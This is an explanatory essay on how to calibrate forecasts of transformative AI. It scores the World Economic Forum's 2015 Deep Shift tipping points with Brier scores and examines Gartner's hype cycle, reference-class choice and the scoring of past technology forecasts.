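# What bundled technology hype cycles teach about calibrating claims of transformative AI

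## What a bundled forecast is

The Fourth Industrial Revolution is a name for a group of new digital technologies, and for the change in work, government and daily life that their promoters expected from all of them together. Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, launched a book on it in January 2016. The Forum made "Mastering the Fourth Industrial Revolution" the theme of that year's Davos meeting of business and political leaders (World Economic Forum, *Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All*, 2016). In *The 4th Industrial Revolution*, an article from the same month, Schwab (2016) expected a transformation greater in scale, scope and complexity than anything in human experience, and added that nobody yet knew how it would unfold.

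A Forum survey gives a better idea of what the name covered. For the World Economic Forum's *13 signs the fourth industrial revolution is almost here*, the Forum asked 800 experts and executives from the information and communications technology sector what they expected by about 2025. Five of the answers:

| Technology | Expected by about 2025 | Share of respondents who expected it |
|---|---|---|
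| Artificial intelligence | The first AI machine on a corporate board | 45% |
| Blockchain | 10% of world GDP held on blockchains, up from about 0.025% | 58% |
| 3D printing | The first 3D-printed car in production | 84% |
| Connected sensors | One trillion sensors on the internet | 89% |
| Smart cities | A city of 50,000 people with no traffic lights | 64% |

### The basic terms

A bundled forecast is a prediction that joins several technologies, uses or effects under one name and one story. "The Fourth Industrial Revolution is coming" is one example. Someone who makes this forecast might mean all five rows of the table, most of them, or a general upheaval that could happen without any of them, and no observation would show which they meant.

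A component claim is one part of a bundled forecast, stated with a measure, a date and a way to tell whether it came true. "The internet will connect one trillion sensors by 2025" comes close, since it has a measure and a date and lacks only an agreed method of counting. The blockchain row is less precise because it compares the assets held on a ledger, which are a stock, with GDP, which is a flow, the amount an economy produces in a year. Two people with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the 10% had been reached.

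The right-hand column gives shares of respondents, which are not probabilities. If the 58% who expected the blockchain claim to come true each thought it slightly more likely than not, and the rest gave it no chance, the group's average probability would be about 30%. If the 58% were certain and the rest thought it slightly less likely than not, the average would be nearly 80%.

The probability of a bundled forecast also depends on whether it requires all of its parts or only one. If it requires all of them, it can't be more probable than its least probable part, and is usually much less probable. If any one part is enough, the forecast is at least as probable as its most probable part. People who use a label like Schwab's rarely specify which they mean.

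Forecasters usually start judging a new claim by comparing it with a set of past cases, called the reference class. For a new business technology, the reference class might be every technology for which a consultancy once published a ten-year market forecast. The base rate is the share of cases in the reference class that had a given outcome. If 12 of 40 such forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual market size, the base rate for that level of accuracy is 30%.

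The choice of reference class can affect a forecast more than everything else in it. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, writing for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, counted two epochal transitions in roughly 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with one of them in the last 300. He used the count only to argue that another such transition would not be unprecedented, but it can also be turned into a rate. Two events in 10,000 years give about a 0.4% chance in any given twenty years, while one event in 300 years gives nearly 7%. Neither figure is obviously right, because the first assumes that the world of Neolithic farmers is a fair guide to the present one, and the second is inflated by starting the window just as the industrial revolution begins.

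A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, of a hundred claims given a 70% probability, about seventy come true. A single claim can't show this; it takes a long record. The Brier score, a common way to grade such a record, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

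### Four other bundles

Schwab's label had company. Promoters of expert systems, the industrial internet, smart cities and blockchain each told a story of the same build.

Expert systems are programs that store a specialist's knowledge and draw conclusions from it. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that such machines would affect everyday work as much as the Industrial Revolution had, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*. They also predicted that "knowledge engineering" would dominate computing by the 1990s, according to a review by the AI researcher John McCarthy (SAILDART, 1983).

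The manufacturer GE used the name "industrial internet" for fitting sensors to jet engines, power plants, locomotives and hospitals and analysing the data. GE (2012) published an estimate by two of its staff, Peter Evans and Marco Annunziata, that this could raise average American incomes by 25 to 40% over twenty years and add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to world GDP.

A smart city runs transport, energy, water, health care and public safety as one connected system. IBM began its "smarter planet" campaign in November 2008, as its chief executive recalled in Palmisano (2010), *Building a Smarter Planet*. At a forum for leaders from 130 cities, the company raised the prospect of city governments that monitor all these services and respond in near real time, according to IBM's *Berlin 2009*.

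A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so strangers can exchange money or property without a bank. Tapscott and Tapscott (2016), in *You might not realise it yet, but blockchain could change your life*, called it the second generation of the internet, with the potential to transform money, business, government and society. The technology research firm Gartner (2019) forecast that it would add $176 billion of business value by 2025 and more than $3.1 trillion by 2030.

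Some of these promises are easier to check than others. GE's trillions are an estimate of potential value, meaning what a technology could be worth if people adopted it as assumed, not a forecast of what it will earn. Its world figure assumes that other countries achieve half of the American productivity gains, and Evans and Annunziata did not put a probability on that. Gartner attached no such condition to its blockchain figures and wrote that the value "will grow" to them, so a reader can hold the firm to the dates. IBM gave neither a total nor a deadline for its smart city.

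The bundles also overlap. Palmisano's smarter planet already included the "Internet of Things", the network of connected devices that also underlies GE's plan. Tapscott and Tapscott wanted blockchains to keep that network's accounts. Schwab's blurb for their *Blockchain Revolution* (2016) placed blockchains "at the heart of the fourth industrial revolution". A forecaster who counts the four bundles as separate failures or successes may be counting one shared assumption several times.

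### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known picture of how expectations of a technology rise and fall also comes from Gartner. Its analyst Jackie Fenn popularised the term "hype cycle" in a report of January 1995, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*, building on Howard Fosdick's earlier "hype curve", according to Word Spy's *hype cycle*. The curve climbs steeply, drops, and then climbs again more gently to a level stretch. Gartner divides it into five phases:

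1. Innovation Trigger. A breakthrough or a demonstration draws publicity. Often nobody has a usable product yet.
2. Peak of Inflated Expectations. Publicity produces some success stories and many failures. A few companies act on it and most do not.
3. Trough of Disillusionment. Trials fail to deliver, interest wanes, and some suppliers go under.
4. Slope of Enlightenment. Firms work out where the technology pays, and suppliers bring out second- and third-generation products.
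5. Plateau of Productivity. Mainstream adoption takes off.

The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is expectations, though the curve is easy to misread as showing how good the technology is. The vertical axis was labeled "visibility" in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), and Gartner changed the label to "expectations" in 2009, according to CIO Wiki's *Gartner's Hype Cycle Methodology*. Linden and Fenn distinguish the hype cycle from two other curves, one for a technology's performance over time and one for its adoption. In their account, hype usually peaks when almost nobody has adopted the technology and the products are poor, and the plateau begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted it or are doing so. Suppliers keep improving the product through the trough between the two, so it can get better while opinion of it collapses.

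So a technology's place on the curve is evidence about what people think of it, and only indirectly about what it can do. Its place also doesn't show when it will reach the plateau. Linden and Fenn allowed two to four years for the fastest technologies to pass through the cycle, five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for "long-fuse" technologies, including AI. They also described technologies that never reach the plateau, and "phoenix" technologies, again including AI, that swing repeatedly between enthusiasm and disillusionment. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) reviews the evidence on how many technologies follow the curve at all.

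### Transformative AI

Gartner's (2025) hype cycle for emerging technologies bundles artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, with humanoid robots, intelligent simulation and several other things under the theme "Hypermachinity". For a forecaster, though, the more important kind of bundle is a term that seems to name one idea but covers several.

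Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Karnofsky introduced this definition at Open Philanthropy in 2016. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered it misunderstood it, partly because it sounds similar to "4th industrial revolution", which usually means a much smaller change. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history to show the difference. The change after the first industrial revolution was far larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, both world wars and the supposed second and third industrial revolutions.

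Even so, the threshold is vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared several definitions and found it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. Karnofsky had seen the problem and offered a second, more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would meet:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives a transition of the required size.
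- AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of world wages.
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

This is an "any one will do" bundle, and Karnofsky's forecast relied on the many paths this leaves open. But each path contains a chain of claims that must all hold, and the second development shows where the chain can break. It concerns what AI could do and at what cost, so it could occur without anyone using the AI. Karnofsky conceded that neither of the two definitions strictly implies the other, so the detailed one could be met while the world stayed recognisably the same.

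The same gap appears in a recent definition. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) defines transformative AI as a set of algorithms that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans and so, "if implemented", fully automate human labour. The definition leaves adoption as a separate question, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) presents two views of it. Those who expect rapid diffusion point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that sufficiently capable systems might solve their own deployment problems. Those who expect slow diffusion answer that regulators, liability, reorganisation and missing infrastructure will delay adoption however capable the systems are. Early user numbers don't settle the disagreement, because trying a chatbot takes a person a few minutes, while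 rebuilding a hospital around one takes far longer.

Economic growth is a step beyond adoption, and it could remain ordinary even if adoption were complete. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys growth models, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which the effect of automation depends on how easily machines can substitute for other inputs, on bottlenecks, and on how research effort produces new ideas. If some essential task stays slow, output can rise only modestly even when AI does nearly everything else.

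The last component is the date, and readers need to know which link in the chain it applies to. Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. Muehlhauser restated this as a chance that someone will have developed it by 2036, and explained that its full impact might come later. A reader who takes "10% by 2036" to mean a 10% chance of a transformed economy by 2036 has applied the date for the first link, development, to the last.

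### Two errors

A forecaster can misjudge such a bundle in two ways. One is to overestimate it, by giving the whole bundle the probability that suits its most convincing part or by adopting the enthusiasm of the people describing it. The other is to overcorrect, by lowering a forecast more than the past record justifies. For instance, a forecaster might dismiss a claim about AI because another technology under the same label achieved little. Linden and Fenn printed a warning against each error on the hype curve itself, with "Don't Join in Just Because It's 'In'" beside the peak and "Don't Miss Out Just Because It's 'Out'" beside the trough.

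The Brier score puts both errors on one scale. If claims of a certain kind come true with frequency q and a forecaster gives them all probability p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for miscalibration, and the second is unavoidable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of such claims come true. Someone who says 40% can expect a score of 0.24, a believer who accepts the story and says 90% can expect 0.49, and a cynic who says 5% can expect about 0.36. The cynic does better than the believer but worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, who can expect 0.25.

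The Brier score is a poor guide to how much an error matters for rare and very large events. If the true chance of transformative AI in some period is 10%, a forecaster who says 1% scores less than 0.01 worse on average than one who says 10%, but understates the expected stakes tenfold. Karnofsky's case for making AI a priority rested in part on this difference. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the probability at 1% or more, but only fairly confident that it would reach 10%, and he needed the higher figure to rank the cause as highly as he did.

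## Splitting a bundled forecast and scoring its parts

No observation could show that "The Fourth Industrial Revolution is coming" was wrong, so nobody can score it as it stands. A forecaster can score the claims inside it, after four steps that should come before any look at the results:

1. List the component claims, including those the story needs but its promoters leave out, such as that customers will pay.
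2. Give each claim a measure, a date and a source that will settle it.
3. Mark the claims that depend on others.
4. Write down the scoring rule. It has to cover claims that were already true, claims that nobody measures, and claims that come true only on a loose reading.

The second step is harder than it looks. Futurists like round years because they leave some room, and Will Higham, who runs the firm Next Big Thing, explained in IT Pro's *2020 vision* that it is safer to call something popular "by 2025" than "in 2024". But a scorer needs an exact day, and "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of that year. The scorer also needs to specify which edition of a source to use, because figures get revised. In 2025, the UN's telecommunications agency raised its estimate of how many people were online in 2024 from 5.5 billion to 5.8 billion (ITU, 2025). A claim that 70% of the world would be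 online in 2024 was false under the first estimate and true under the second.

Marking which claims depend on the same assumption keeps a scorer from counting one mistake several times. If ten claims all need most of the world to be online, and most of it isn't, the ten misses are closer to one error than to ten. The scorer sets the scoring rule before the results are known because a long list of predictions nearly always contains a success to boast about. The futurist Andy Hines (2009), in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, points out that anyone who makes enough predictions will eventually get one right by chance, and will tend not to mention the dozens of others.

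### The Deep Shift survey

The World Economic Forum's 2015 survey of technology executives and experts is a good case to practise on because the Forum had already split the forecast into parts. Its council on software and society wrote down 21 "tipping points", each a specific event or threshold. In March 2015 the Forum asked respondents when each would occur, with answers running from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", plus "never", and received 816 responses. The Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) reports the share who chose ten years or less for each item as the share who expected it by 2025. The council had some stake in the answers, since its members included an executive from Siemens and Marco Annunziata, co-author of GE's estimate for the industrial internet.

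Ten years from March 2015 is March 2025, but extending the deadline to 31 December gives the respondents the benefit of the doubt. Two scoring rules make sense. The strict rule counts an item as a hit if its words were literally true by the end of 2025 and weren't yet true when the respondents answered. The generous rule also accepts a looser reading or an event from before the survey. Anyone who scores a 2015 list today already knows how some of it turned out, so they can't follow the fourth step in full. Publishing the results of both rules still leaves them less room to pick the flattering one.

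| Tipping point | Expected by 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people wearing clothes connected to the internet | 91.2% | Far short, unless watches are clothes | Miss | Miss |
| 90% of people with unlimited free storage | 91.0% | 74% at most, the share online | Miss | Miss |
| 1 trillion sensors on the internet | 89.2% | Tens of billions of connected devices | Miss | Miss |
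| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 86.5% | Robots at work in a hospital pharmacy since 2011 | Miss | Hit |
| 10% of reading glasses connected to the internet | 85.5% | Smart glasses still a niche product | Miss | Miss |
| 80% of people with a digital presence | 84.4% | About 74% at most | Miss | Miss |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 84.1% | Cars on sale with some printed parts | Miss | Hit |
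| First government to replace its census with big data | 82.9% | Denmark, with registers, in 1981 | Miss | Hit |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 81.7% | None | Miss | Miss |
| 5% of consumer products 3D-printed | 81.1% | Far below 5% | Miss | Miss |
| 90% of the population using smartphones | 80.7% | 59% using mobile internet | Miss | Miss |
| 90% of the population with regular internet access | 78.8% | 74% | Miss | Miss |
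| Driverless cars 10% of all cars on US roads | 78.2% | A few thousand, among nearly 300 million vehicles | Miss | Miss |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 76.4% | None | Miss | Miss |
| 30% of corporate audits performed by AI | 75.4% | AI as an aid to human auditors | Miss | Miss |
| First tax collected via a blockchain | 73.1% | Bitcoin payments in Ohio, converted to dollars | Miss | Hit |
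| Over half of home internet traffic for appliances | 69.9% | Mostly video | Miss | Miss |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 67.2% | Private cars far ahead | Miss | Miss |
| First city of over 50,000 with no traffic lights | 63.7% | Thimphu, already so before the survey | Miss | Hit |
| 10% of world GDP stored on blockchains | 57.9% | Below 10% | Miss | Miss |
| First AI on a corporate board | 45.2% | SKAI, in Kazakhstan | Hit | Hit |

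The strict rule gives one hit and the generous rule six. None of the eleven items with shares above 80% was a hit under the strict rule.

### How the items fared

Four of the items depend on how many people are online. According to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), 74% of the world's population used the internet in 2025. That figure is enough to score the item on internet access. It also limits how many people can have free storage or a digital presence, since people who are offline can hardly have either. For smartphones, GSMA, the mobile operators' association, counted 4.8 billion users of mobile internet at the end of 2025, or 59% of the population (*The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025*, 2025). The smartphone item still fails if only adults are counted, because 86% of adults own a mobile phone of any kind, according to Global Findex data cited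 in Dinero's *The expansion of mobile phone use is driving connectivity*.

Still, these misses came closer than some of the others. The Forum put internet use at 43% of the world's population when it ran the survey, and the share rose by about 30 percentage points over the next ten years. The Forum also wrote that three-quarters of humanity would be online "in only a few years", but that took the whole decade. Nobody has put an implantable phone on sale or transplanted a printed liver. Pass-or-fail scoring would count reaching 74% against a target of 90% the same as producing no phone at all, so a scorer should also record how far each claim got.

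Nobody keeps a reliable count of the world's connected sensors or of consumer products made by 3D printers, so the verdicts on those items rest on how far the forecasts were from reality. There are tens of billions of connected devices, and each would need dozens of sensors to make a trillion. The audit item is harder to settle because "performed" is ambiguous. Auditors were using AI for parts of their work by 2025, and someone who counts that as an audit performed by AI could argue for a hit.

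Three of the generous hits were arguably true before anyone answered the survey. UCSF (2011), a medical centre in San Francisco, announced a pharmacy where robots counted and processed patients' medicines, and reported no errors in the first 350,000 doses. The Forum never defined "pharmacist", so a machine that fills prescriptions could count as one.

The census item goes back further still. Denmark ran the world's first census based entirely on government registers in 1981, according to Anita Lange of Statistics Denmark, and her colleague Lars Thygesen writes that registers have since replaced the traditional census there. If linked registers count as "big data", the event happened 34 years before the Forum asked about it. If they don't, later reforms of the same kind don't count either. New Zealand will also switch to administrative data, along with sample surveys, but not until 2030, according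 to RNZ's *Five-yearly Census to be scrapped from 2030* (2025).

Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, had no traffic lights when the survey was taken. That month the travel writer Tim Blight (2015), in *Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan*, described it as the only national capital without them. The government had once installed lights at the main junction but removed them after people complained that they were "too impersonal", and a traffic warden went back to directing the cars. The city had passed 50,000 people long before the survey. EBSCO's *Thimphu, Bhutan* gives just over 79,000 at the 2005 census, and the National Statistics Bureau's *Thimphu Thromde at a Glance, 2022* (2022) gives 114,551 for 2017. Thimphu still had no traffic lights in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *No red light, no green light, just hand signals* (2026). The Forum filed the item under smart cities and presumably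 meant that sensors and software would make traffic lights unnecessary, but its wording also covers Thimphu and every large city from before traffic lights were invented.

Events like these also make the percentages harder to interpret. The Forum added up everyone who answered "10 years" or less, which presumably includes those who answered "it has already happened". Some of the 86.5% for the robotic pharmacist may have given that answer.

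The two generous hits other than the AI director need a loose reading. By 2025 drivers could buy cars with 3D-printed parts in the chassis, but the tyres, glass and electronics still came from ordinary factories. Ohio let businesses pay taxes in bitcoin from late 2018 until 2019, but a payment company converted the coins and the state received dollars.

### Computing the Brier score

Hines distinguishes predictions, which are yes-or-no statements about a date, from forecasts, which give a likelihood. The Deep Shift list fits neither category neatly, because each item is a yes-or-no statement with a percentage that isn't a likelihood. Provisionally treating the percentage as a likelihood is still useful for seeing what follows.

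The 21 shares average 77%. As probabilities, they imply 21 × 0.77, or about 16 hits. The Brier score for the list is:

B = (1/21) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share for item i, read as a probability, and oᵢ is its outcome, 1 or 0. Connected clothes contribute (0.912 − 0)² = 0.83, and the AI director contributes (0.452 − 1)² = 0.30. The whole list gives these scores:

| Case | Hits | Brier score |
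|---|---|---|
| Nothing came true | 0 | 0.611 |
| Strict rule | 1 | 0.615 |
| Generous rule | 6 | 0.48 |
| Generous rule, plus five doubtful items | 11 | 0.33 |
| 50% on every item | Any | 0.25 |
| Shares perfectly calibrated | About 16 expected | 0.16 expected |

The strict score is slightly worse than the score for no hits at all because the AI director came true even though the shares put it below 50%.

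The fourth row reads the wording about as loosely as possible. It counts a watch as clothing, a phone number as a digital presence, and an AI-assisted audit as an audit by AI. It also lets "the population" in the internet and smartphone items mean the population of a rich country. That last reading has some support, since ITU finds 94% of people online in high-income countries, and the Forum's own text named Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as the countries closest to having 90% of adults on smartphones. But a target that a few countries had nearly met in 2015 was hardly a forecast of upheaval. Even with all five concessions, the shares score worse than answering 50% to every item. Beating that score would have taken at least eleven hits, and eleven would have been enough only if most came from the items with the highest shares.

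If the outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster with these numbers would nearly always get between 12 and 20 hits. The true range is wider because four of the outcomes depend on internet use and several more on cheap connected sensors, but six hits is still far below it. The shares didn't separate hits from misses well either, since the hits under generous scoring had an average share of 73% and the misses 79%.

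The respondents may have been less overconfident than these scores suggest, because they picked dates, not probabilities. Someone who thinks an event is only 60% likely within ten years will reasonably tick "10 years", so a high share can hide modest confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone who ticked ten years or less thought the item 70% likely by 2025 and everyone else thought it 30% likely. The average probability then drops from 77% to 61%, the implied number of hits drops from 16 to 13, and the strict Brier score improves from 0.615 to about 0.375. The generous score becomes 0.32. Both are still worse than 0.25. The survey is good evidence that the respondents' dates were too early, but it provides little evidence of how overconfident any one of them was.

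### The missing "never" answers

The Forum also published an average year for each item, from 2018 for free storage to 2027 for the GDP on blockchains. These averages exclude "never" answers. An appendix explains that the Forum considered this sounder than giving "never" an arbitrary number, "for example 50". The appendix also lists the share of "never" answers for each item.

For some items, counting the "never" answers changes the average date a lot. The timeline puts the AI director and the driverless cars both in 2026, but 30.5% of respondents said there would never be an AI on a board, while only 1% said driverless cars would never make up a tenth of cars on US roads. If "never" counts as fifty years, the average for the AI director moves to about 2038 and the driverless cars stay in 2026. The blockchain item, which 20.4% answered with "never", moves from 2027 to about 2035.

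The Forum was right that fifty is arbitrary, but it could have avoided the problem by using the median, the date by which half the respondents expected the event. "Never" then counts as later than any date, so nobody has to choose a number for it or for "20+ years". More than half the respondents expected each item except the AI director by 2025, so the medians for the other 20 items are no later than that. The averages for some items are later because a minority chose distant dates. Driverless cars, for example, got an average of 2026 although 78% of respondents expected them by 2025.

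Articles that repeated the dates left out the caveat about "never". Tuck School of Business' *6 amazing technologies and when you can expect them* said the first implantable phone "will be commercially available" in 2023, and TechRepublic's *The 21 technology tipping points that will transform our world* said the same. In Nextgov's *Tech Experts Predict What 2025 Will Look Like*, the writer misread the item on consumer products to mean that only 5% of them would be 3D-printed, and concluded that consumer goods would stay largely untouched. But 81% of respondents had said that printing would reach 5%, which would have been an enormous change.

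### A board seat for SKAI

The AI director is the only strict hit, although it drew the most "never" answers and had the lowest share for 2025. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, built an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) on a Kazakh language model and loaded it with the board's papers since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists SKAI as one of eight members and gives 26 September 2025 as the date it joined. It first took part in a meeting in October, as an "independent digital member" with voting rights, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

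This fulfils the forecast only weakly. The government is the fund's only shareholder and the prime minister chairs the board, so no outside investor had to agree. At the October meeting, SKAI supplied figures showing that purchases from domestic producers were up 75% on a year earlier, and estimated that the fund would far exceed its purchasing plan. The government's account, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), is nearly identical to the fund's, and neither mentions a vote by SKAI. The fund lists four independent directors, all of them people, and only the announcement describes SKAI as independent.

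Whether this counts as a hit also depends on the deadline, because SKAI joined six months after the survey's tenth anniversary. It is also unclear whether SKAI was the first AI on a board. The fund claims only that it was the first in Central Asia. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture-capital firm, announced in 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board, although VITAL lacked the legal standing of a director.

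The hit is still valid, because the item asked for an AI on a corporate board and SKAI has a seat and a vote. But the Forum also listed benefits it hoped would come with such an event, including more rational, less biased decisions and the reorganisation of outdated bureaucracies. One seat on one state-owned board is little evidence of those benefits.

Eight of the 21 items describe a first, such as the first printed liver or the first city without traffic lights. The other thirteen describe an amount, such as 10% of cars or 90% of people. All six items that came true under the generous rule are firsts, and none of the amounts was reached under either rule. A single organisation can achieve a first, and may do so partly for the publicity, but changing a tenth of all American cars takes millions of buyers and many years of replacing old vehicles. The respondents seem not to have allowed for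 this. On average, 79% of them expected each amount to be reached by 2025, while 74% expected each first.

A forecaster who cares about AI in company decisions could rewrite the item as an amount: "By 31 December 2025, AI systems with a vote hold at least 1% of the board seats at companies in the S&P 500, according to the companies' annual filings." SKAI would not count towards that share, and the forecaster would learn something about how large companies make decisions if the forecast missed. The original wording can stay on the list as a separate claim about whether anyone would try.

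## Choosing which past technologies to compare AI with

After splitting a claim into parts, a forecaster needs a base rate for each part, and that rate depends on which past cases the forecaster counts. In the Deep Shift list, 29% of the items came true under the generous rule, but none of the items that described an amount did. So for a new claim that AI will do a tenth of some kind of work by 2035, a forecaster would start at 29% if comparing it with the whole list, and near zero if comparing it only with the items that described an amount.

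The choice of comparisons is much wider for AI as a whole. Someone can defend comparing it with blockchain and expecting disappointment, or comparing it with electricity and expecting a new economy, without having looked at anything AI does.

### How memory picks the cases

People usually list past technologies after learning how they turned out, and they remember the failures as hype but not the successes. Almost nobody now describes the internet, the smartphone or cloud computing as hype that came true, though all three had enthusiastic promoters. A list of "hyped technologies" is therefore selected for failure, and a list of "great inventions" for success.

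Suppose promoters push 40 new technologies and 12 succeed, a base rate of 30%. Years later, people remember 20 of the 28 failures as hype, but only 2 of the 12 successes. Someone who studies only the technologies remembered as hype would find a success rate of 9% (2 of 22).

Writers group expert systems, the industrial internet, smart cities and blockchain together largely because they remember them as oversold. This makes them a flawed reference class for AI, since they can show how a forecast goes wrong but not how often forecasts do.

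*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) found the opposite gap in one magazine's predictions, which left out several large successes. In 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005, MIT's *Technology Review* listed ten emerging technologies that it expected to have a profound effect on the economy soon. Funk looked up the sales of each one, mostly for 2015. Seven of the 40 were too vague to have a market. Of the other 33, four had sales above $10 billion (data mining, smart grids, biometrics and distributed storage) and 14 had sales below $100 million. Eight technologies that the magazine never listed had also passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion, cloud computing at $175 billion and the Internet of Things at $130 billion.

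A forecaster who used only the magazine's lists would conclude that about one promising technology in eight becomes a big business. That is a fair estimate for the editors' picks, but the lists omit most of the technologies that changed the economy in those years. These omissions look worse than they were, because Funk found the eight missed technologies in the business press, which covers successes, and some were closely related to technologies on the lists. For example, the editors had picked grid computing and wireless sensor networks, which are close to cloud computing and the Internet of Things.

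Three rules leave less room for choosing a convenient class:

1. Set the membership rule before checking outcomes, and use only what people knew at the time. "Every technology on Gartner's 2005 chart" is a usable rule. "Technologies that were overhyped" isn't, because nobody could have applied it in 2005.
2. Include the successes, and also the cases that nobody talks about any more.
3. Match the kind of claim. "This will exist", "a tenth of people will use it" and "it will raise national income" have different base rates, and so do five-year and thirty-year forecasts.

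### Testing the hype cycle

Gartner's annual charts seem to satisfy the first rule, since the firm fixed each chart's list of technologies when it published the chart. The curve also implies a base rate. If it holds, a technology at the peak will fall, and one in the trough will probably recover.

Michael Mullany, of the venture-capital firm Icon Ventures, wrote *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), republished by Machine Learning Times, after finding no retrospective of Gartner's hype cycle charts. Icon Ventures judged that the charts' predictions had held up "not that well." The article starts with the first chart, from 1995. Some of its technologies, such as object-oriented programming, had since become too ordinary to notice. "Emergent computing" had vanished, and speech recognition, which seemed nearly ready in 1995, took decades longer. Across the charts since 2000, Mullany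 found that few technologies passed through a recognisable hype cycle, and that Gartner had failed to spot most of the important ones early in their adoption. The smartphone, for example, apparently first appeared in 2006, already on the Slope of Enlightenment.

Mullany thought the hype cycle curve seems true because people remember their past predictions as better than they were, and because they recall successes more easily than failures.

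The Economist extended the exercise in August 2024, estimating that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use. Many others came into wide use without going through this cycle. Of those that fell into the trough, six in ten never came back, which implies that a technology in the trough has about a 40% chance of recovery. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, about half of the set fell into the trough, because the fifth that recovered are four in ten of those that fell. It is therefore a mistake for promoters or critics to treat the trough as either a stage on the way to success or the end.

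Dedehayir and Steinert looked for the hype cycle in Gartner's own technology databases and found that it didn't fit the firm's reports consistently. They kept the idea that expectations can peak, collapse and recover, but proposed looking for those movements within existing models of a technology's life cycle, without assuming that every technology goes through them.

These tests have weaknesses. Gartner places a technology by looking at share prices, media mentions and questions from its clients, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*, so a test based on the charts depends partly on the judgment of Gartner's analysts. Gartner's Mark Raskino told the newspaper that a cycle can last from 10 to 30 years, so some technologies from the 2010s may still be partway through theirs, and the figure of a fifth may be too low. Gartner also removes names from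 the chart and adds new ones, so a renamed technology can look like a failure.

In the same week as The Economist's article, Gartner (2024) announced that generative AI had passed the Peak of Inflated Expectations. The evidence above suggests that this was little reason to expect a trough, and even less reason to expect a plateau by a particular date. The announcement also had no bearing on what the models would be able to do, and they have improved greatly since.

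### How accurate old technology forecasts were

Lists of old forecasts that were later scored are a better source of base rates. The best known is a list of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967 and thought very likely to arrive by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate them. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from 1990s works, including a novel. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that named a year. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, reported on predictions about Alzheimer's and heart disease that one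 group of experts made in 2001 and another judged in 2017.

| Study | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | An average rating of "okay" or better from the panel | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | A fully tested system, a product on sale or a system in use, in any developed country | 76%, with partial credit |
| Fye and colleagues, up to 10 years ahead | The event happened close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
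| Fye and colleagues, 11 years or more ahead | The same | 14% |
| Shekelle and Goldman | Close to correct, or right about the direction | 15 of 17 |
| Funk | Sales above $10 billion | 4 of 33 |

The results run from 12% to 88%, and much of that spread comes from the middle column. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right if the event missed the named year by no more than 30% of the forecast period. For example, a forecast made in 2010 for 2020 was right if the event happened between 2017 and 2023. They would have counted a technology that arrived in 2014 as a miss, but Kott and Perconti would have counted it as a hit because they asked only whether it existed by the deadline. So the 14% and the 76% don't contradict each other.

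Kott and Perconti also made choices that affected the 76% figure. Leaving out forecasts too vague to judge raised it, while deleting conditions such as "if research makes enough progress" lowered it. The ten judges, all senior civilian scientists of the US Army, often had to guess what a forecaster had meant. The study didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone forecasting them, which Kott and Perconti considered a more serious limitation than the others. Shekelle and Goldman did count them, and found three breakthroughs that the experts of 2001 had missed.

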